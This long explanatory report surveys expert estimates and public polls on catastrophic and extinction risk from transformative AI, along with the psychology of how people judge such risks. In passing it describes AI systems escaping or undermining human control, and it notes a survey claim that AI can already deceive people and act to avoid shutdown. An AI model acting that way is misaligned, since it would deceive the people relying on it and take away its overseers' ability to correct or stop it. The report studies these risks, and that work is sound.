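# Public risk attitudes toward transformative AI and how the framing of risk shapes acceptance

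## What gamble is the public being asked to judge?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would equal or exceed that of the industrial revolution. A system could qualify by remaking the economy without being superintelligent, which means far exceeding the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some of the people who build and study these technologies say publicly that they could bring very large benefits but also carry some percentage chance of disaster. Research on public risk attitudes examines how likely everyone else thinks disaster is, how much risk of it they would accept and in exchange for what, and whether their answers change when the same odds are described differently.

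"Disaster" can mean a catastrophe, which kills a large share of humanity, or extinction, which kills everyone. Even when the death tolls are fairly close, the outcomes differ enormously because survivors of a catastrophe can rebuild. Specialists often add permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain any real say over their future. Inside AI laboratories, "p(doom)" is shorthand for the probability of these outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI to design biological weapons to AI systems escaping human control.

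### The terms of the bet

Supporters expect AI to raise productivity, speed up scientific discovery and change industries from health care to finance, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists health care, research and education among the fields where general-purpose AI is already useful.

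The downside of the gamble is that people could lose control of AI, perhaps permanently. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed where they have the chance. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result, while others think the necessary abilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

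Humanity also gets only one trial of the final outcome. A drug company, by contrast, can test a new compound on a few volunteers before selling it to millions, and an aircraft maker can lose a prototype. Smaller AI failures may come first and frighten people into acting, but forecasters disagree about whether this will happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some panel members expected warning events to bring protective rules before deaths reached a catastrophic scale.

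Finally, those who would bear the loss are mostly not those who decide. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate how vulnerable various groups are to AI risks and how responsible each group is for dealing with them. On five-point scales, the experts rated the public 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk and 2 or 3 for responsibility on most. They rated developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 for responsibility. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same split exists in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability law make up for it in those fields. For AI, these safeguards are new or missing, and the public has not given the kind of consent a patient gives before a risky operation.

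### The odds specialists give

Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk they were competent to judge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about a much larger harm under two assumptions about AI in 2030: a "slow" world, where it is a capable assistant to human workers, and a "rapid" world, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

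The research group AI Impacts has polled published AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and released them in September 2026. A Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports the results. In the table, a median is the middle answer, and a mean is the average, which a minority of very high answers can raise.

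| Survey | Harm | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | No new safeguards | 21.5% (mean) |
| Same | Same | Same | Practical, cost-effective safeguards | 12% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | By 2030 | Slow / rapid progress | 0.08% / 1% (median) |
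| Same | Same | By 2100 | Slow / rapid progress | 2% / 10% (median) |
| AI Impacts, as given by Portfolio | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No end date | None | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |

The 21.5% and 1% estimates cover roughly the same years, and most of the gap between them probably comes from how each study defines the harm. The Delphi study can count a financial disaster that kills nobody as catastrophic, while the Forecasting Research Institute's survey sets the threshold at about 800 million deaths. For a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the institute's median expert forecast is 62%.

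Summaries of expert estimates tend to leave out the definitions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the Delphi result as a one-in-five chance, over five years, that AI either acquires dangerous abilities with weapons or does damage that might cost millions of lives. A reader would not guess from this that financial losses alone could meet the threshold for catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but these chances cannot be added up because the risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one of them comes true.

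The risk estimates that were widely reported in September 2026 came from individuals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, in a post that Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade but called the risk from existing models low, so his estimate is about future systems. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, told the BBC that a 10% chance within about a decade did not seem unreasonable to him, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly",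 which may or may not mean human extinction.

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures and Hubinger's 10% are not estimates of the same thing, so they can't be compared directly.

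Bengio and colleagues give no such headline figure for loss of control. They report that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly" because experts have different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of how many houses have burned and how many have not, but there are no past superintelligences to count. Some ingredients of the risk, such as cybercrime, do have a record. For others, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own, Saeri and colleagues note that historical base rates are missing, and they describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief. Waiting would help little. Suppose one specialist puts the chance of human extinction in the coming decade at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If the decade passes safely, the result favours the second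 specialist by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. If extinction occurs, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Evidence about how AI systems behave can and should shift these estimates, but it cannot turn them into frequencies.

### Expected value

The standard way to weigh a gamble is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. Take a ticket that pays $100 with a probability of 90% and costs its holder $500 with a probability of 10%. Its expected value is

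0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $500 = $90 − $50 = $40.

If a gamble has a gain B, a loss L and a probability p of the loss, its expected value is (1 − p) × B − p × L. A ticket with a 90% chance of gaining $100 and a 10% chance of losing $500 therefore has an expected value of $40. Someone who plays a thousand of these tickets will end up roughly $40,000 ahead, but someone who plays only one will either gain $100 or lose $500. Plenty of sensible people would rather have a certain $40 than the ticket, even though the expected value is the same.

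The result also depends heavily on p. At a 20% chance of loss, the same ticket is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $500, or minus $20, which turns a good bet into a bad one. AI specialists' estimates of p differ by far more than a factor of two. The formula also requires a common unit for the gain and the loss, which is easy when both are in dollars but harder when the loss is everyone's death.

### What a survey can find out

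Saying that someone is "worried about AI" can refer to three different attitudes. Perceived risk is how likely or how bad a person thinks a harm is. Risk tolerance is the highest chance of that harm they would accept for a stated benefit. Support for a policy is whether they want a particular measure, such as a pause in development.

A hypothetical nurse, Dana, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in her lifetime. She would accept at most a 1% chance in exchange for cures to most cancers, so by her own figures the gamble is a bad one. She still opposes a national pause, because she expects other countries to carry on and wants her own to stay ahead. If a colleague persuaded her that the real risk was 0.5%, the gamble would become acceptable to her, even though her tolerance for risk hadn't changed. She might also come to support the pause at the same moment, if she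 heard that the other countries had agreed to join it. A pollster who asks Dana only about the pause will therefore learn very little about how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Similarly, when The Straits Times reports that 55% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, the figure doesn't show how likely they think disaster is or how much risk they would accept.

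A poll's results depend on who answers it. A representative sample resembles the whole population in the ways that affect the answers. Pollsters try to achieve this through how they recruit people and by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Reuters/Ipsos questioned 1,277 American adults and reported a margin of error of 3 percentage points, which is about what the usual rule of thumb gives (one divided by the square root of the sample size). That margin covers only chance variation in who gets sampled, not errors caused by people who never answer surveys or by a badly worded question.

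*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates the effect self-selection can have.

Before that event at Harvard University, attendees gave AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment an average probability of 50.5%. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2% to a similar question in 2023. The attendees were likely to be worried about AI risk already, which may explain part of the gap, but the questions also differed slightly and two years of AI progress separated them. Neither group is representative of the public. The researcher sample also has a selection problem, because only about 10% of those AI Impacts invited to its latest survey replied, as Portfolio reports.

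A representative sample can show what a population thinks. To find out what changes people's minds, researchers use survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different wordings or messages and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior worry, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording or message. But people usually answer within minutes of reading a few sentences, and they may answer differently after a month of news or when something real depends on their choice.

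The meaning of a difference between groups depends on what the researchers varied. In the strict sense, a framing effect is a change in choice that follows a change in description while the facts described stay the same. "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years" and "a 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone within ten years" are equivalent, because subtracting either probability from 100% gives the other. If people accept the gamble in the second wording and refuse it in the first, their choice depends on something other than the odds. It is easy to break this equivalence by accident, for example by writing "a 90% chance that AI goes well", because the 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone includes futures in which it kills half of humanity.

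Other messages add facts or emphasize some over others. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. The probability is roughly Hubinger's, but Axios adds a comparison with an industry that would never be allowed to take such a risk, and a reminder that no solution exists. A paragraph about cancer cures would push readers the other way, also by adding or emphasizing facts. People who change their minds after reading either one may be reasoning well, because they have learned or remembered something that matters. That is much harder to say of people who change their minds because a 10% chance of catastrophe is restated as a 90% chance of avoiding it.

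## How likely do people think an AI catastrophe is, and what do they want done?

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, as AI researchers were warning that their own technology could kill everyone. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

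The 17% are more pessimistic than almost any specialist. Even Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction at 70%, which is below "almost certain", and the median AI researcher's estimate is 10%. The 26% are harder to interpret, because one person may call a 1% chance of the end of humanity "moderate" while another reserves the word for 30%. The poll therefore shows that most Americans don't dismiss the idea that AI will destroy humanity, but not that most of them expect it.

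Other pollsters have asked about the same danger in different words. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked in October whether the growth of AI brought a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Pollsters for the magazine The Argument asked voters whether extinction because of AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how many people are concerned about a threat to human survival.

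| Poll | When, and who answered | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, for The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | Destruction of humanity is almost certain, or a significant risk | 37% |
| Same | Same | The above, or a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
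| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9 to 13 October 2026; 2,545 adults, with only half of them answering some questions | High risk of extinction | 33% |

Across the three polls, 27% to 37% of respondents expressed a strong belief in the danger, a fairly narrow range given the polls' different wordings, dates and samples. The figures above 60% all include people with weaker beliefs. Someone can be concerned about a threat to human survival while thinking it very unlikely, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down.

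More people see a high risk of other harms from AI than of extinction. In the ABC poll, the share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality, and 33% for extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which draws on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worry about people using the models to harm others. Quinnipiac also found more worry about human misuse.

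Perceptions of risk differ somewhat by political affiliation. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of each group answered "almost certain". The ABC poll found a wider gap on extinction, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk.

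### Other countries

Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian account, reports that in each of these countries and the United States, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. On average, 12% thought destruction almost certain. The American figure was 17%, so the average for the other five countries must be about 11%. Americans therefore stand out mainly in the share who thought destruction almost certain.

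In the poll, the share of people who want to pause AI development ranges from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. These figures are easy to misread as estimates of the danger. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, says near the top that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause, but its own figures put support at about half. Only Britain exceeds 50%, by less than one point, and the poll's margin of error is 2.2 points.

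Australians seem much less worried. In October 2025, the polling company Roy Morgan asked them by text message whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". Of the 3,543 respondents, 25% said yes and 75% said no (*Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves*, 2025). The question probably explains part of the difference from Politico's results, because someone who expects disaster in fifty years has to answer no, and someone who thinks the risk is real but tiny may well do the same. The survey also took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026.

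Roy Morgan's figure is useful mostly because it can be compared with the one from 2023, when 20% said yes. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the critical gaps in this research, so even two data points are helpful.

### Slower, but not stopped

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of Americans think AI technology in their country is developing too quickly and 8% think it is developing too slowly. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly".

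In the September polls, support fell as the demand got stronger, from a slowdown to a pause to a complete stop. The Straits Times reports that in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. Politico asked people whether AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The pause was chosen by 48% and continuing by 31%, with 22% undecided. Trump voters were close to evenly divided (44% to 40%), while Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%. Very few people in the CBS survey wanted to stop AI completely.

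CBS News gives two reasons why people want to slow AI without ending it. Most Americans think their country needs AI to stay competitive and, in particular, must develop it faster than China. They also think it can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Many people also already benefit from AI. In the ABC poll, 50% called it good for them personally, although 57% called it bad for society. A pause would let people who benefit from AI keep what they have, which may be why the phrase "good enough" appealed to them.

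Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents were given a description of "Superhuman AI", the survey's name for superintelligence, and judged several reasons for and against building it. Of these respondents, 67% said solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 66% said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. Since these shares add up to 133%, at least 33% of respondents accepted both reasons.

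When the survey then asked how development should proceed, 30% said that nobody should ever build Superhuman AI. About 34% would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, and 16% wanted normal business development or maximum speed. The 30% figure is compatible with CBS's finding that very few people want to stop AI, because the two surveys asked about different things. Someone can oppose building superintelligence and still want to keep using chatbots and hope that AI leads to new cancer drugs.

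People who want AI slowed also tend to want rules for it. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that mandatory safety and security standards were preferred to every alternative tested in June 2026. The group has an interest in that result, but Quinnipiac and Rutgers found support in the same direction.

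### Safety or the lead over China?

If most Americans want AI to slow down and also want to beat China, a pollster can learn more by asking them to choose between the two. Their choice seems to depend a good deal on what the pollster tells them they would have to give up.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to ensure safe and responsible AI development, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar result from a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, in which 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that manages the risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. But few people like to oppose being careful, and neither poll, as reported, told respondents that the careful country would lose its lead, so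 they could choose safety while assuming that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

Politico's poll found Americans "split on whether it’s acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" in order to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, as quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Nearly half of Trump voters said the United States must not fall behind other countries even if that meant taking risks, IRTAFAX reports. Another poll, about a week apart, found a majority of more than three to one, but the public was divided when the question included falling behind.

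The mention of falling behind probably explains some of the difference between the two polls' results, but we can't tell how much because the polls had different respondents and their questions differed in several ways. A survey experiment could measure the effect by giving one random group the Reuters question and another the same question with an added clause about falling behind.

Britons and Canadians were more willing to let their country fall behind in exchange for safety: 53% would accept this, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). It is probably less of a sacrifice for them, since neither country is in the lead.

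Americans could have both a slowdown and their lead if China slowed down too. But this would probably take an agreement, and Americans are divided about working with other countries on AI. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026), 51% said the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulation and 49% said it should act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats favored coordinating, while about 6 in 10 Republicans favored acting independently.

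When people rate goals one at a time, fewer consider competing with China important than keeping AI under human control. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* adds that about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. Because this format involves no trade-offs, it can show which goals people favor but not which they would give up.

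### How firm are these opinions?

September 2026 was an unusual time to poll people about AI. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about extinction, a colleague had backed him, and the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slower pace. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about these calls. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who said their technology could kill humanity really believed it, while 26% thought it was marketing. The polls may have captured alarm that will fade within a few months.

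Polls on the pace of AI are evidence against this. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% giving that answer in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. Between those polls, an Economist/YouGov poll found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The comparison is rough because Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", while AP-NORC's three main answers account for nearly everyone. Still, there is no sign of a jump in September, and the differences between pollsters are larger than the change from February.

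Views of AI had also been getting worse before the warnings. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%. In the Rutgers surveys, the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. As early as May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

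The evidence on extinction itself is thinner. In June, 27% called it likely, and in October, 33% saw a high risk of it. The questions were different, so the six-point gap could come from the news, the wording or both. To measure how September's warnings affected this belief, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after them.

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but just 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Roughly nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of the sample, left AI off their list. It's hard to believe they all meant "likely" as they would about losing their job.

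Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". The poll asked for the top two issues, so someone could care about AI and still rank it third. People may also leave out a danger because they see no way to affect it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, mentioned *Terminator* when he spoke to the Associated Press about AI, then said, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it". The poll was also taken before September, so AI may rank higher now. But a politician deciding whether to spend effort on AI risk would be right to look at the 6%, because voters who agree with a policy but rarely think about it are unlikely to punish anyone for ignoring it.

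Some people may not have had an opinion until the pollster asked for one. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only about half said they had thought about AI's long-term impact on society with some frequency. The others still gave opinions on Superhuman AI, shortly after reading a description of it. Some respondents also seem not to have followed the questions closely, since 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to build Superhuman AI. Some of them may hold that view, perhaps because they find extinction far-fetched, but others probably misread "very bad reason" as "very bad thing".

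People tend to agree with survey questions that invite agreement. In the same survey, people rated several approaches to AI development separately, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. A year later, after much more alarming news, a Politico poll that had respondents choose between a pause and continued development found 48% support for a pause. Respondents who rate proposals one at a time can support two that contradict each other. Among the adults who knew least about what AI can do, an immediate pause was one of the three most popular approaches, yet 39% of this group also supported unrestricted development.

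Pollsters can word questions to limit the effect of people's habit of agreeing with statements. Roy Morgan gave half its sample the statement that AI creates more problems than it solves and the other half the reverse, so that this habit would push the two halves in opposite directions. Overall, 65% still thought AI creates more problems than it solves. Politico asked respondents to choose one of two views or say they didn't know.

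Bryson Gillette can also point out that better-informed people were more worried. Among those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 79% called extinction a good reason not to build Superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. If the fear came from ignorance, the lowest scorers should have been more worried. But the test is flawed because it gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people already alert to the dangers would tend to score higher. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, an unusually high 46% were open to unrestricted development.

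In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who use AI every day described themselves as worried about it, compared with half of all Americans. Experience with AI therefore doesn't seem to cure the fear, though Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thinks fear has run ahead of experience. Magyar Nemzet reports that he sees a familiar pattern of panic over new technology in Politico's six-country poll, where a third of respondents had never used AI software or had done so very rarely.

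People who keep using AI may still be worried about it. Dreksler and colleagues warn that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press, regularly uses AI to create assignments and is deeply concerned about what it does to children. There is little conflict between the two, because writing every assignment herself would take up some of her evenings and wouldn't change what AI companies do.

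## Why does AI risk feel different from other risks?

A teacher who uses AI to write assignments can stop whenever she likes, but she can't opt out of an AI catastrophe. Differences like this affect how people react to a risk, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Suppose one technology kills 40,000 people every year, one or two at a time, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 40 million at once. The expected toll is 40,000 deaths a year in both cases, but most people seem to care about more than that number. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, point out that nuclear power often feels less safe than driving, although car crashes kill and injure far more people.

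### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In 1969, Chauncey Starr tried to infer which risks society accepts from the ones it already lived with. He plotted the estimated deaths from activities such as flying and using electric power against their estimated benefits. For the same benefit, the public appeared willing to accept about 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity, such as a hobby, than from an involuntary one, such as living near a power plant. Starr also suggested that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make up for eight times the risk.

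Starr's data can't support figures this exact. Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted them in *Revealed Preferences*. The curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen dropped it, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the 1.8 power. The two curves cross, so no single ratio separates voluntary from involuntary risks. With these exponents, each doubling of the benefit shrinks the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk roughly twentyfold.

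A single assumption could also move a point a long way. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen used another method and got about $100. How Starr sorted activities is also open to question. He counted driving as involuntary, but the people Fox-Glassman and Weber surveyed in 2013 rated it slightly more voluntary than involuntary.

Accident records also measure an activity's actual danger rather than how dangerous people thought it was. A miner who took the job without knowing its accident rate hadn't accepted that rate in any useful sense.

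Otway and Cohen thought that choice and personal control play an important part in whether people accept a risk, but they called it speculative to put a number on the effect. A regulator therefore can't use Starr's ratio to decide how much safer than skiing AI should be. Still, it is reasonable to expect people to be stricter about a risk that AI companies impose on them than about one they choose.

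### Dread and unfamiliarity

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people about risks directly. For *How safe is safe enough*, which they published in 1978, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, judged 30 activities and technologies, from food coloring to nuclear power. Participants rated risks or benefits, said whether the current level of risk was acceptable, and scored each item on nine seven-point scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in August 2013 with 75 American adults. These are their average scores for two of the items:

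| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Voluntary | Involuntary | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Timing of harm | Immediate | Delayed | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Known to those exposed | Precisely | Not known | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Known to science | Precisely | Not known | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Personal control | Uncontrollable | Controllable | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Age of the risk | New | Old | 5.7 | 3.7 |
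| Pattern of deaths | One at a time | Many at once | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Dread | People can think about it calmly | People dread it at a gut level | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| If something goes wrong | Certain not to be fatal | Certain to be fatal | 4.7 | 5.7 |

Scores on these scales overlap. People tend to dread the same hazards that they consider uncontrollable and likely to kill many at once. Factor analysis finds a few underlying scores that account for such overlaps, much as a single score for body size would account for most differences in height, weight and shoe size. In both studies, two underlying scores accounted for most of the variation, including 84% of it in 2013. Psychologists usually call them "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

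The ranking of the 30 items by perceived risk had barely changed in 35 years (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order). But nuclear power, which stood out as unfamiliar in 1978, had fallen to tenth place in unfamiliarity. Dread had become more important and now included lack of choice and control.

In the 2013 data, people tended to rate hazards as riskier if they were more dreaded, but less risky if they were more unfamiliar. Handguns, a familiar hazard, were rated the riskiest. After Fox-Glassman and Weber adjusted for the other scales, newer hazards did tend to be rated riskier. It would be unwise to rely on any one of these results, because the data cover only 30 items and the nine scales overlap.

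People also don't always want to reduce the risks they rate highest. On average, the 2013 participants thought the risk from handguns was about acceptable. In 1978, half of all judgments were that an item should be safer, compared with about a quarter in 2013. Differences between the two groups of participants may explain part of the change, since neither was a representative sample, but many of these technologies had also become safer.

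AI was not one of the 30 items. Three more recent studies apply the rating method to it: *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares Germany with China, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024). They focus on AI's perceived risks, benefits and value, so its position on dread and unfamiliarity still has to be inferred.

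A superintelligence that escaped human control would presumably score near the extreme for being new, involuntary, uncontrollable and deadly to many people at once, which would put it beyond nuclear power on both dimensions. It is less clear whether people actually dread it. Most of the voters who told The Argument that human extinction from AI was likely left AI off their list of top issues, which looks more like calm than gut-level dread.

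 Everyday chatbot use, meanwhile, is voluntary and increasingly familiar, so a survey that asks about "AI" in general mixes two very different risks.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides more direct evidence about control. It reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much the machine decided for itself. Support fell as the machine's role grew, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. This fits the idea that people mind losing control, but some may think it wrong for a machine to decide to kill, however reliably it does so.

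In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks separately. Both groups considered existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did. The experts may not be typical of their field, because the researchers contacted 8,000 to recruit 120.

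Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, sees more agreement between the public and experts on AI risk. The public has tended to rank the risk of a nuclear disaster much higher than experts do. But in a study he cites, 912 college graduates put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, and AI experts put it at 3%. College graduates aren't the whole public, and Mandel says the basis for the agreement is obscure. Two groups can give similar estimates for unrelated reasons, for example if a film frightened one and a technical argument persuaded the other.

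The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi would be wary of letting such reactions guide policy. In *Risk within Reason*, they argue that society gives too much weight to vivid, improbable risks and to frontier technologies whose dangers are hard to estimate, and does too little about voluntary risks such as driving and diet. This is a good objection to spending heavily on trace carcinogens. It is a weaker objection to worrying about extinction from AI, because even a 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. People who object to a risk because nobody asked for their consent are also not making a mistake about its size.

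### Liking AI and fearing it

The more useful people find a technology, the safer they often judge it to be. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* describes this as a consistent pattern across fields such as gene technology and nuclear energy. One explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a technology's risks and benefits by how they feel about it. Someone who likes a technology will judge its benefits high and its risks low, even if they know little about either. But useful technologies aren't necessarily safe, and people usually tolerate a dangerous one only if it is very useful.

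The 1978 and 2013 studies found no clear relationship between risk and benefit across the 30 items. This is weak evidence against the heuristic, at least in 2013, because the heuristic is about how the same person judges both risk and benefit, and in that study one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits.

To test it on AI, researchers have to ask about risks and benefits separately. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) used a single scale, from "risks definitely outweigh the benefits" to the reverse. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer but thinks it might also kill everyone could end up in the middle of that scale, as could someone who expects it to do very little.

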